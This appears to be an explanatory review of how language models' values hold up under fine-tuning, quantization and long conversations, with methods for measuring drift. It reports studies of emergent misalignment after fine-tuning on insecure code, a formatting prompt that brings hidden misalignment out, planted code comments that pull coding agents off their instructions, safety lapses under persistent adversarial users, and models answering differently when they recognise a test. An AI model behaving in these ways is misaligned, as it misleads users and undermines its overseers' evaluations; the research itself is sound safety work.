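# Stability of a Language Model's Values under Weight Changes and over Long Interaction

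## What the two kinds of stability are

A large language model is a neural network that writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. People use these models for advice, research and jobs that run unattended for hours. Their output leans in some directions more than others, for example towards caution rather than speed, or comfort rather than candour. Researchers call these leanings the model's values, though the word need not imply anything like human conviction. Values are stable to the extent that the leanings stay the same when something else changes.

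One kind of stability is whether a model's values persist when its weights change, for example through further training or compression to run on cheaper hardware. The other is whether they persist over a long conversation, where the weights stay fixed but all the accumulated text affects the next reply. Most research examines only one of these, and values that persist through weight changes may still shift over a long conversation.

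### Weights and context

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how it turns input text into a prediction. Developers set them by training, which begins with pretraining on a huge body of text. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Assistant Axis* that pretraining leaves the network able to continue text in the voice of many different characters. In the later stages, together called post-training, developers train the network to play one character, the helpful AI assistant, using sample conversations, human ratings and sometimes a written specification.

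Fine-tuning means training an existing network further on a chosen set of examples. Developers use it in post-training, and customers use it to adapt models to their own purposes. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources. It leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a correction to add to them, which is the product of two thin matrices. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a rank-8 correction has only 65,536 numbers to learn, compared with about 16.8 million in the full matrix.

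Compression changes a model's weights without teaching it anything new. Quantization rounds each weight to one of a small set of permitted values (sixteen in a 4-bit copy) so the model takes up less memory. Pruning sets some weights to zero, generally those whose removal seems to harm the model least. A weight perturbation is any change to a model's parameters after the reference version, which includes all of these changes as well as random noise.

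Context is all the text the model takes in when it replies. It includes the system prompt (standing instructions that an operator places ahead of the conversation), the earlier turns, and the output of any tools the model has used. The network uses its weights and the context to compute activations, which are long lists of intermediate numbers between input and output. It computes new activations for each new text but keeps the same weights from one conversation to the next.

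What can remove a trait depends on whether it is stored in the weights or in the context. *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing* (2026) illustrates this with style of speech, not values. When a system prompt set the style, the model kept to it until about turn 36. The conversation then exceeded the context window, and the software discarded the oldest text, including the style instruction. Adherence immediately dropped to zero. When the researchers edited the same style into the weights, adherence stayed above 98%.

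### The two comparisons

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, W, its context, C, and chance, because the model uses W and C to assign a probability to every possible reply and the software then draws one. A value readout is a procedure that turns answers, actions or activations into a score for what the model favours, and V(W, C) is the score for weights W in context C. The score may be a single number, such as the share of dilemmas in which the model picks honesty over kindness, or a list of numbers. *Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024), the first study of value stability in language models, used a 40-item psychological questionnaire to score models on ten basic values, including tradition, power and benevolence.

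Now let d be a weight perturbation, C0 a reference context (usually a short exchange), and Ct the context after t turns. Stability under weight perturbation asks how far

V(W + d, C0) lies from V(W, C0),

and stability over long interaction asks how far

V(W, Ct) lies from V(W, C0),

in both cases beyond what the readout's own errors would produce.

Other papers use similar notation. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's answers to a question x without and with accumulated text c before it, written as p(y | x, ∅) and p(y | x, c). This is the second comparison with the weights left implicit. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) writes expressed values as v = C(P, E), where P covers the weights and E the prompt. C here is the step-by-step reasoning that combines the two, not the context. V(W, C)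 treats that reasoning as part of what the weights and context produce. But switching reasoning on shifted the value profile of every model tested, so a comparison has to keep that setting fixed.

Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* shows that one readout can serve for both variables. Anthropic placed 309,815 conversations, spread evenly over three Claude models and twenty languages, on four axes such as warmth versus rigor, adjusting for the task, the topic and the values users expressed. Comparing models varies W, and Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards warmth and deference while Opus 4.7 leaned towards caution and depth. Comparing languages varies C, and Claude leaned furthest towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic and furthest towards rigor in English and Russian. The design separates these two influences, which are easy to confuse, but neither comparison is quite a stability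 test, because two separately trained models differ by far more than a small d and a change of language is not a growing conversation.

The choice of C0 can affect how stable a model's values appear. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between pairs of countries or outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and also with no task. These choices imply an exchange rate, which is how many lives in one region a model trades for one life in another. When the task changed, the exchange rates changed by a median factor of 2.47. On the country comparisons, all five models favoured rich countries more with no task than they did on average across tasks. A bare question is therefore one context among many. If a researcher uses it as C0 and measures again after a long coding session, the result mixes the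 effect of length with the effect of switching to code.

### A running case

Suppose a developer finishes a model and tests it in short exchanges of a few messages each. A third party then takes the published weights, rounds them to four bits and offers the copy in an app. A user of the app talks to it for a hundred turns. There are four combinations of weights and context here:

| | Short exchange | After a hundred turns |
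|---|---|---|
| Developer's weights | V(W, C0) | V(W, C100) |
| 4-bit copy | V(W + d, C0) | V(W + d, C100) |

The developer tests only the original model's values at the start of a conversation. A study of quantization also tests the quantized model at the start of a conversation, and a study of long conversations tests the original model after many turns. Neither study tests the quantized model after many turns, which is what the user encounters.

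One might hope to get there by addition. When the scores are numbers, the total change splits exactly into three parts:

V(W + d, C100) − V(W, C0) = [V(W + d, C0) − V(W, C0)] + [V(W, C100) − V(W, C0)] + I

The first bracket is the effect of rounding, the second is the effect of the conversation on the original model, and I is the interaction, or how much more the hundred turns move the 4-bit copy than the original. If I is zero, separate studies of rounding and conversation are enough. If it is large, a model can pass both studies and still fail when a user has a long conversation with the 4-bit copy.

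Large interactions do occur, at least for fine-tuning. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of ordinary helpful chat and code with hidden security flaws. Training on flawed code alone is known to cause emergent misalignment, in which narrow harmful data leads to bad behaviour in many other areas. Mixing in ordinary chat seemed to prevent this. On open-ended questions about wishes, boredom or making money, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even when flawed code made up 90% of the data. But when they added a system prompt asking for the answer as a Python string, which resembled the training examples, the rate rose to 22.3% with only 20% flawed code in the mixture. The new weights gave few misaligned answers in the standard context, and the formatting request is harmless in itself, but combining them produced misalignment.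 The experiment changed the prompt rather than adding a hundred turns, and changed the weights by fine-tuning rather than rounding, so it doesn't settle the size of I in the running case. It does show that testing new weights in a single context is not enough to call them safe.

A developer's evaluations can miss unwanted behaviour in its own model even when no third party is involved. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed unwanted behaviour that the company's existing evaluations had missed, and that its models retained instructions less well over long runs. In the notation, V(W, C0) was a poor guide to V(W, Ct) for large t.

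### Four things that studies measure

So far V has meant whatever a readout measures, and studies with "values", "safety" or "drift" in their titles measure at least four different things.

The sense of "values" closest to the ordinary one is the model's own priorities, meaning what it favours when nobody has given it a role or an objective. Questionnaires without a persona measure these priorities, as do the forced choices of Trhlik and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues define such values as a "latent and stable preference structure", which makes them stable by definition. A measure that could show values to be either stable or unstable is more useful for testing their stability.

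Refusal of harmful requests is narrower. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) measured the rate of safe responses in conversations of up to 101 messages, counting both speakers, while a simulated user kept pursuing one harmful objective. The rate fell, and the researchers attribute this to the user's persistence without claiming that length alone caused it. The finding concerns what the model will help with and gives little information about how it would rank honesty against loyalty.

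An assigned character is a role, with its own values, that someone asks the model to play. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) gave simulated people value profiles from a large international survey and found that, by a strict criterion, only 1.9% of those played by GPT-4o drifted. It measured drift from the position a persona took in its first two conversations, so a persona that departed from its assigned profile at the start and then stayed put counted as stable. Despite the low drift rate, the simulated society as a whole ended up with a distorted spread of values. The assistant that post-training produces is also a character, the default one, and Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to it.

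Last, an agent may have an assigned goal, which is an objective or constraint from its instructions. Goal drift is a departure from that goal during the task.

Several experiments have shown that a model's refusals and its broader values can change separately. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example. After fine-tuning on insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to a selected set of harmless questions 20% of the time, up from 0%, but models trained this way typically still refused explicitly harmful requests. Models fine-tuned to stop refusing complied with harmful requests but did not show the broad misalignment. In the running case, a third party who checks only that the 4-bit copy still refuses to help with weapons learns something about its refusals but very little about its other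 values.

Rounding gives a smaller example. Kovač and colleagues tested Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct and a copy with its weights rounded to 4 bits after short chats on unrelated topics such as chess and grammar. With no assigned character, the order in which the model ranked the ten values correlated across topics at 0.84 for the original and 0.82 for the copy. When the models played characters from Tolkien, the researchers measured how well the characters kept their order on each value, which gave 0.43 for the original and 0.30 for the copy. This is a different statistic, so 0.84 and 0.43 are not directly comparable. Within each test, though, rounding barely reduced the stability of the model's own priorities and reduced that of the assigned characters somewhat more.

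Stability in one respect can cause instability in another. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents twelve requests in a row under a standing instruction that favoured one value, and planted comments in the code that argued for a competing one. When the instruction favoured efficiency and the comments argued for security, GPT-5 mini was violating the instruction in every run by the ninth request. When the two values were swapped, it largely kept to security. A firm priority from training probably weakened the assigned goal, so measuring the model's goals would show drift even if measuring its priorities showed none. The pattern is not universal, since Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy under the same kind of pressure.

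### Stability is not goodness

A small distance between two readouts means that little has changed, so a model that started with bad values still has them. For example, if the reference version W is the insecure-code model, a 4-bit copy that still recommends crimes at the same rate would get a perfect stability score.

Zhang and colleagues found a milder form of this in ordinary models. They put survey questions to 106 models and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 people. Fine-tuning models to follow instructions reliably moved their average position and made their answers cluster more tightly, but it did not reliably bring them closer to the human average. GPT-4.1-mini was among the most consistent models, with a spread of 0.065, and stood about twice as far from that average as people typically stand from one another. Claude Opus 4.6 was far more scattered, at 0.480, and much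 nearer. (Nearness to the average survey respondent is not goodness either, but it is at least a different thing from consistency.)

Not every change is a failure. Kovač and colleagues distinguish wanted changes in the values a model expresses, such as those caused by an instruction to play Gandalf, from unwanted ones, such as those caused by a chat about chess. Changes caused by arguments are harder to classify. If the user in the running case gives a good reason at turn sixty and the model revises its view of a dilemma, the readout changes, but a thoughtful person would have changed their view too. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, says Claude's character and values should remain "fundamentally stable" across contexts and under persistent pressure. It also says Claude should approach ethics "nondogmatically" and may come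 to disagree with the document itself after genuine reflection.

Measuring how far a model's values move doesn't show whether the cause was reflection or mere pliability. Geng and colleagues offer some evidence on this from a mixture of moral dilemmas and requests that models might refuse. After ten rounds of persuasion by another model, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 72.7% of cases when the persuader used information and in 64.4% when it used elite cues (endorsements by prominent people). DeepSeek V3.1 changed its position in 37.8% of cases with information and 42.2% with elite cues. A model that was weighing reasons should show a wider gap in favour of information, so most of this movement looks like pliability. However, the experiment did not grade the arguments, and some of the changes may have been improvements.

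The same difficulty arises with weight changes, because retraining is one of them. Anthropic's document acknowledges that training may leave Claude with flawed values, possibly without Claude being able to detect it, and asks Claude not to undermine the people who would correct them. If fine-tuning could not change a model's values, people could not use it to correct flawed ones. The developer in the running case wants the model's good values to survive the third party's rounding and any bad values to change in the next round of training. Rounding and retraining are both written as d, so a study of stability has to decide beforehand which changes should leave V unchanged.

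## How to measure each kind of stability

Measuring either kind of stability takes five steps. The researcher chooses a measure of the model's values, fixes a reference version and context, disturbs the model by a known amount, runs a null comparison (a disturbance that should not matter), and summarizes the resulting curve as a number. Choosing the measure needs the most care, because no later step can correct a score that has little to do with how the model behaves.

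### Four kinds of readout

Questionnaires require the fewest resources. Kovač and colleagues used the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-40), which psychologists wrote for people. Each item describes a fictional person, and respondents rate on a six-point scale how much that person resembles them (*Teaching Values to Machines*, 2026). To see how context affects the scores, Kovač and colleagues had each model chat with a second copy of itself playing a human user. They then inserted one questionnaire item as the user's last message, with the answer options in random order. They used a separate copy of the same chat for each item so that no answer could influence another. With five topics, five random seeds and 50 or 60 assigned characters, testing one model took 50,000 to 60,000 queries.

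In a forced-choice test, the model must pick one of two options. *GYROval* (2026), which compares instruments for measuring values, describes one such test, LitmusValues, by Chiu and colleagues. The model answers 3,000 dilemmas with only "Action 1" or "Action 2". Another model has already labelled each action with the values it serves, so each answer counts as a win for some values over others. The Elo system, which is also used to rank chess players, turns these wins into a ranking of sixteen values.

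A stability study should record the margin, the log-probability gap between the two actions, because a model's preference can weaken without changing which action it picks. If the margin is 2, the model gives its preferred action a probability of 88%. If a disturbance cuts the margin to 0.5, the probability falls to 62%, but a model set to output its most likely answer (as in LitmusValues) still picks the same action. When the developer does not expose probabilities, the study should sample each answer many times instead.

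Forced choices also show only relative priorities. If everything became equally less attractive to a model, its choices would stay the same. Trhlik and colleagues partly avoided this problem when they converted choices into utilities, which are numerical scores for how much a model favours each outcome. They included "no change" among the outcomes and fixed its utility at zero in every context, so the utilities of the other outcomes could rise or fall relative to it.

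Behaviour in scenarios is closer to what a developer wants to know than answers to survey questions are. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) tested twenty models by having them choose between pairs of tasks and then perform the ones they chose, because stated and actual preferences often differ in people and may differ in models too. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a wider move in the field from survey questions to choices in detailed scenarios. When the behaviour is free text, however, it has to be graded, and graders make errors. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, had both people and language models rate replies for verbosity, meaning unrequested preambles, disclaimers and offers. The language models' ratings correlated 0.87 with word count, against 0.44 for the people's. If a model's replies grow longer during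 a conversation, an automated grader like this could report a change of character when only the length has changed.

An activation probe can measure a trait without asking the model about it. The researcher finds a direction in the model's activations along which the trait grows stronger, then measures how far the activations lie along it. Lu and colleagues averaged this measurement over each reply to score how close the model was to its default assistant character at each turn. The scores generally stayed level in coding conversations but often moved away from the assistant end of the scale in conversations about therapy and philosophy. This default character is related to the model's values but is not the same as them.

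Probe scores and self-ratings can move in opposite directions. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, tracked four affective states in eight models over ten-turn conversations, using both probes and the models' self-ratings from 0 to 9. For wellbeing, interest and focus, the ratings rose on average while the probe scores fell. Asking for a rating shifted the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and so did an unrelated question about the length of the last reply. The researchers removed each question and its answer before continuing the conversation. Any study that measures the same conversation repeatedly should also remove them, and should take its probe scores before asking the model anything.

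### Whether questionnaire scores predict behaviour

A questionnaire can be unreliable, so that its scores change when nothing relevant has changed, or invalid, so that its scores are steady but have little to do with behaviour. Tests in 2025 and 2026 found some unreliability and a great deal of invalidity.

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models established tests of sexism, racism and moral views. Rewording the items changed most models' answers no more than it changed people's. Reversing the order of the answer options changed the models' answers far more, and Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism test. Test scores had weak or negative correlations with behaviour, such as the wording of reference letters the models wrote for men and women. Models that scored as less racist tended to show more racial bias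 when recommending neighbourhoods to live in.

One possible explanation is that questionnaires written for humans cover the wrong things. Contreras tested this by writing 300 items about habits that language models have, such as refusing too readily. The 25 models' answers were very consistent, with an internal reliability of at least 0.93, where 1 is perfect. Yet the average correlation between what models reported and how people rated their replies was 0.09. For caution, the trait that human raters scored most reliably, it was −0.14. These are traits of style and manner, but the result shows that a questionnaire designed for language models can produce highly reliable scores that are almost unrelated to behaviour.

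Both studies compared models with one another. Stability concerns changes within one model, and a questionnaire that ranks models badly could still detect those changes. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, come closer to testing this. They ran each of 11 models under 54 combinations of temperature (how random the sampling is), random seed and system prompt, and checked whether its self-reports and behaviour changed together. Answers to broad personality questions did not predict behaviour. Answers to questions about the specific behaviour predicted it better, with an average correlation of 0.40 across risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty when the model answered the questions and did the task in the same conversation.

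When the researchers put the questions and the task in separate conversations, the correlation for honesty fell from 0.67 to 0.53, and for sycophancy from 0.47 to about zero. Only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation overall. Much of the original agreement probably arose because the model had its own answers in its context during the task. This is another reason to ask each question in a disposable copy of the conversation.

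Highly repeatable results can hide missing answers. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave nine models seven questionnaires five times, in Chinese and English, and got similar profiles each time. But 13% of items produced no valid answer, ranging from 2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 38% for DeepSeek-V3.2. If rounding a model's weights leads it to answer items it used to decline, its average score may change even though its earlier answers stay the same. A study should therefore compare only the items that both versions answered and report the rest separately.

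The way a questionnaire is given also affects the results. *When AI Takes the Couch* (Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues, 2026) asked models to play therapy clients and gave them clinical questionnaires. ChatGPT in its extended thinking mode scored 80 out of 80 on a worry scale when each message contained one item, but 16, the lowest possible score, when one message contained the whole questionnaire. The paper links such drops to the model recognising the test. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) found that results on a survey of human values depended on whether models reasoned before answering and on how the software selected their words. It recommends letting models reason and sampling dozens of answers to each question.

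Questionnaires are still useful for studying stability, because a large change in PVQ-40 scores shows that the model's answers have changed. But an unchanged score is weak evidence that behaviour is unchanged, so a study that relies on questionnaires should include at least one task in which the model has to act. Kovač and colleagues, for example, had characters decide how many coins to give a beggar. Characters who scored higher on benevolence gave more, but the correlation was below 0.3 even for the most stable model.

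### Rank-order and ipsative stability

A readout's scores for several values can be stable in more than one way. Kovač and colleagues borrowed two definitions from psychology. Rank-order stability concerns one value across a population, such as whether Gandalf scores higher on tradition than Frodo both after a chat about grammar and after a chat about chess. Ipsative stability concerns one individual across its values, such as whether Gandalf scores higher on benevolence than on power after both chats. The measure for each is the correlation between two orderings. The population can consist of characters that one model plays or of several models.

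Spearman's rank correlation, a common way to compare orderings, is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of things in the order and d is how many places each one moves. Suppose a model ranks five priorities as honesty, kindness, fairness, loyalty and tradition, and after a disturbance kindness and fairness swap places. Two priorities have moved one place each, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. Now suppose instead that the order holds but all five scores drop by one point. The correlation is exactly 1, although the model has become less committed to everything on the list.

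To catch a drop like that, a study needs a measure of average change, such as Cohen's d, which divides the change in the mean by the typical spread of the scores. *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (2023) compares six models on average change, rank-order stability and ipsative stability, and which model is most stable depends on the measure. It also warns that a model can look stable while failing at the task. For example, a model that always picks the first option will look perfectly stable once the researcher averages over both option orders.

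A high correlation can also hide considerable movement when the list is long. Trhlik and colleagues had models rank fifty outcomes in different writing tasks, and the orders from any two tasks correlated at 0.96 on average. A typical outcome can still move about four places at that correlation, by the formula above. Between at least one pair of tasks, 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly. These included human lives in different regions, whose order matters more to most people than the order of large and small sums of money.

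When Kovač and colleagues lengthened chats in which Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct played Tolkien characters, rank-order stability fell from 0.42 after three messages to about 0.16 after 43, while ipsative stability stayed level. Each character's priorities still came out in much the same order whatever the topic, but the researchers concluded that the characters were drifting towards one shared set of priorities.

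That level line doesn't show whether values change during a chat, because Kovač and colleagues compared chats on different topics at the same length, never a long chat with its own beginning. A character whose priorities changed in the same way on every topic would still get a high score. To measure stability over long interaction, as V(W, Ct) against V(W, C0), the researcher has to correlate the order of priorities after t turns with the order at the start.

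### Reference, dose and null comparison

To measure how weight changes affect a model's values, researchers usually compare the changed model with the 16-bit version that the developer released. To measure drift over a long interaction, they compare later turns with an early point in the conversation, and the choice of that point can change the result. Martorell and Bianchi found that the biggest shifts in their probes came between the first and second turns. When they left out the first turn, the drift in focus was no longer significant. Reporting results against both the first turn and a slightly later one would show whether the model keeps drifting or only shifts at the start.

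For weight changes, the dose is the amount of training or the size of the error added to the weights. Training steps are easy to count, but a step at a high learning rate moves the weights further than one at a low rate, so a study should also report how far the weights moved. The number of bits is a poor measure of rounding error because two methods of making a 4-bit copy can produce different errors. It is better to measure the error relative to the weights. *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (2026) adds random noise in proportion to the spread of each weight matrix, then adjusts the amount for each model using questions kept out of the final test. It measures capabilities, but the same procedure would work for values. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) goes further by halving and doubling a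 model's own rounding error.

For interaction, the dose is the number of turns or tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). These measures can differ, since a hundred one-line exchanges may contain less text than five long ones. A study can vary the number of tokens separately by using short messages in some conversations and long messages in others, with the same number of turns in each.

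The baseline for weight changes is a copy of the model that has lost almost no precision. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026), a study of task accuracy, uses an 8-bit copy and treats its disagreements with the 16-bit original as the noise floor. If the 8-bit copy differs from the original on 4% of choices in value dilemmas and the 4-bit copy differs on 5%, rounding to four bits has had very little effect on those choices.

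When measuring stability over long interaction, the control is a neutral conversation of the same length. *AMEL* (2026) studies bias in yes-or-no judgements rather than values, but its design would transfer well. It presents each test item with no history, and again after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier judgements. The earlier answers are 90% "yes", 90% "no" or, in the neutral histories, evenly split. Comparing the neutral history with no history gives the effect of length, and comparing a one-sided history with the neutral one gives the effect of content. Researchers can also keep the user's messages and replace the model's earlier replies with neutral text of equal length, as in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026).

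Even a harmless disturbance will produce some statistically significant results. When Trhlik and colleagues reworded their prompts, 10% of comparisons on one model passed the usual significance test. Varying the temperature gave 5%, the rate expected by chance, and changing the writing task gave 37%. Readers need the two smaller figures to judge how much of the 37% was noise.

### Summarising a drift curve

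Measuring at several doses gives a curve, and there are three common ways to reduce it to one number. End-point change, the difference between the last readout and the reference, is simple but misses anything that happens in between. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) labelled each turn of real sessions for drift from the agent's assigned role and task. In sessions about physical wellness, drift rose from 3% of the assistant's turns at the start to a peak of 38% about two-thirds of the way through, which an end-point score would have missed.

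The area under the drift curve is the sum of the drift at every turn, and dividing it by the number of turns gives the average. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, used the area to measure drift in assigned characters. They asked each simulated person about its concerns, emotions and motivations before a conversation and again at intervals during it. Software converted the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and drift was one minus the similarity between the new list and the original. The area covers the whole conversation, but a brief collapse and a slight, constant drift can produce the same area.

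The average shift over a conversation and the change from its first turn to its last can even have opposite signs. *Model vs. User* (2026) reports conversations in which the researchers steered the assistant towards one value while a simulated user pulled towards a competing one. For one pair of values, self-direction and security, the average shift was towards the steered value in all three models. But from the first turn to the last, two of the three moved strongly in the opposite direction, because they expressed the steered value forcefully at the start and less forcefully later.

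Time to first failure is the number of turns before a defined lapse, such as choosing deception in a dilemma where the reference version chose honesty. Many conversations end before any lapse, so the researcher knows only that the time to failure is longer than the conversation. Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed for patients who outlive a study, accounts for these conversations. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) applies it to whether models keep their answers consistent under hostile questioning. Conversations with the most accumulated drift stayed consistent for a median of 4.2 rounds, while most low-drift conversations were still consistent near the end of the test. Depending on the statistical model, high-drift conversations were 1.9 to 2.7 times as likely to fail at any given moment.

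Time to first failure is the summary most sensitive to noise. If a readout falsely detects a lapse on 2% of turns, 87% of hundred-turn conversations will contain at least one false alarm. The neutral conversations need the same analysis. A study might also count a lapse only when it appears in two consecutive readouts.

The choice also depends on the shape of the curve. *Drift No More?* (2025) models the drift at the next turn as the current drift plus a systematic push, some random variation and the effect of any reminders. If the push weakens as drift grows, the drift levels off. For example, if the push is 0.1 minus half the current drift, the drift levels off at 0.2. Once a curve is flat, the end-point hardly depends on when the researcher stops, but the total area under the curve keeps growing with every turn, so areas are comparable only between conversations of equal length. For the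 hundred-turn app in the running case, a sensible report would give the full curve, with time to first failure for serious lapses and average drift for everything else.

### Measuring both on the same models

To find out whether the two kinds of stability go together, a study has to measure both on the same models with the same readout. The natural design tests every version of a model at every conversation length. It might use four versions (16-bit, 8-bit as the null, 4-bit and 3-bit) and four lengths (0, 10, 30 and 100 turns). With 200 dilemmas in both option orders and twenty conversations for each of the sixteen combinations, each model gives 128,000 answers, close to the 122,500 that Trhlik and colleagues collected from each model in their utility experiment. The number of conversations matters more to the statistics than the number of dilemmas, because all the answers that follow one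 conversation share its peculiarities.

The researcher also has to decide whether to give every version the same prepared transcript or let each write its own replies. With the same transcript, any difference between versions must come from how their weights respond to that text. If each version writes its own replies, small differences can build on one another, as they would for the app's user. Running both tests would separate a version's response to the same text from the effect of its own earlier replies.

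The quantity of interest is I, the interaction from the running case. Suppose the models choose honesty at these rates:

| | Short exchange | After a hundred turns |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 90% | 80% |
| 4-bit copy | 80% | 64% |

During the conversation, the original drops 10 percentage points and the copy drops 16, so I is −6 points and the copy seems more fragile. In odds, however, the original falls from 9:1 to 4:1 and the copy from 4:1 to 16:9. Both fall by a factor of 2.25, so I is zero on the log-odds scale, which for a choice between two options is the margin.

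Both scales are valid. Percentages matter to the app's users because they describe the answers people actually get. The margin is better for testing whether rounding makes a model more susceptible to conversation, because the same change in the margin moves percentages more when a choice is close than when it is nearly certain. Researchers should choose their scale before seeing the data and preferably report both.

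A fitted model uses all sixteen combinations at once:

margin = a + b × (weight dose) + c × (length) + k × (weight dose × length).

Here b is the effect of the weight dose at the start of a conversation, c is the effect of conversation length with the original weights, and k is the interaction between dose and length. If drift levels off, the equation should treat the effect of length as a curve, because the flattening can otherwise distort k.

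### Correlating the two kinds of stability

The crossed design shows how weight changes and conversation combine to affect a model. To test whether models that resist one also resist the other, the researcher scores each model's change under a weight perturbation and its change over a conversation, then correlates the two scores across models. This correlation is unreliable when the sample of models is small.

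Suppose the correlation r across nine models is 0.5. To estimate the uncertainty, we can convert r to Fisher's z, which is ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), or 0.55 here. Its standard error is 1/√(n − 3), or 0.41. Going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back gives a 95% interval from about −0.25 to 0.87, which is compatible with anything from a weak negative relationship to a very strong positive one. At an observed correlation of 0.5, the interval would exclude zero only with at least sixteen models.

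Unreliable scores pull correlations towards zero, which makes them harder to detect. The reliability of a score is the share of its variation between models that reflects real differences. The highest correlation two scores can be expected to show is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. With reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, a perfect correlation would appear as about 0.65, and a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.32. A study needs about 37 models to distinguish a correlation of 0.32 from zero. Contreras estimated this maximum before interpreting his near-zero results. It was between 0.55 and 0.78, so the human ratings were reliable enough to reveal a strong relationship if there had been one.

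Stability scores are quite likely to have reliabilities of 0.6 or lower, because each score is the difference between two readouts and contains the errors of both. If a readout has a reliability of 0.9, and models' scores before and after the disturbance correlate at 0.8, the reliability of the change is only (0.9 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.8), or 0.5. Ranking models by how much they change is hardest when the changes are small.

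The change under weight perturbation and the change over a conversation are normally measured from the same starting score, V(W, C0), which can create a false correlation between them. If error makes that score too high for one model, the model's score will seem to fall in both cases. When all the readouts have independent errors of equal variance and no model has changed, the two measured changes will correlate at 0.5 on average. The remedy is to measure the starting score twice, with separate samples, and use one measurement for each change.

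Models from one developer also share data and training methods, so nine models from three developers provide less evidence than nine unrelated ones. Contreras repeated his analysis leaving out each developer in turn, which shows whether a result depends on a single developer's models.

General capability could produce a correlation too. More capable models may keep more of their performance after rounding and also keep better track of long conversations, without their values being any more firmly held. Suppose the two stability scores correlate at 0.5 with each other and at 0.7 with a capability test. The correlation that remains after allowing for capability is

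(0.5 − 0.7 × 0.7) / (1 − 0.7²) = 0.02,

which is practically nothing. Capability matters within each model as well. A 3-bit copy may choose differently because it no longer understands the dilemma, so the test should include factual questions in the same two-option format. If accuracy on those collapses, the change in value choices is uninterpretable.

Correlating across dilemmas instead of models reduces some of these problems. For each model, the researcher can check whether the same dilemmas' margins move most both under rounding and during a conversation. With 200 independent dilemmas, an observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.39 to 0.60. The researcher can then pool results from several models with Fisher's z, as Kocielnik and colleagues did with their within-model correlations. Differences in capability between models don't affect the result, because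 each model is compared only with itself. However, this would show whether the same values are fragile under both kinds of disturbance, not which models are fragile, which a developer choosing between nine models would still need to know.

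## How fine-tuning changes a model's values

Fine-tuning moves the weights in a direction set by its training examples, unlike rounding, pruning or random noise. Post-training gives a model its values in this way, so later fine-tuning can change them, on purpose or by accident.

### When a model acquires its values

Post-training usually has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate sample replies. In preference optimization, it learns from pairs of replies in which a person or another model has marked one as better. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked values through both stages. The researchers fine-tuned four pretrained models, Llama 3 at 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 at 4 and 8 billion, on either WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, or Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and replies.

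The study measured a model's values with 550 questions, fifty on each of eleven topics such as immigration and abortion. The model wrote five answers to each question, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. The study treated the average of these estimates for a topic as the model's value on that topic. It therefore measured the model's own priorities as they appear in its opinions on contested questions, not its refusals.

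Supervised fine-tuning changed these opinions quickly. In the smaller Llama model, training on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, and the change was essentially complete after 9% of the training steps. Training on Alpaca barely affected the probability of a neutral answer but raised that of a supportive one by 0.15. The effects differed because 72% of the sampled WildChat examples were neutral, while 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive. People use both datasets mainly to teach models to follow instructions, so the change in opinions was a side effect.

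Preference optimization on two popular datasets usually changed the model's values much less. Most of the shifts Bhatia and colleagues list for one dataset are below 0.15, although one method, SimPO, raised support on climate change by 0.27. The preferred and rejected replies in these datasets mostly take the same stance and differ in length or tone, so they provide little training signal for changing the model's opinions.

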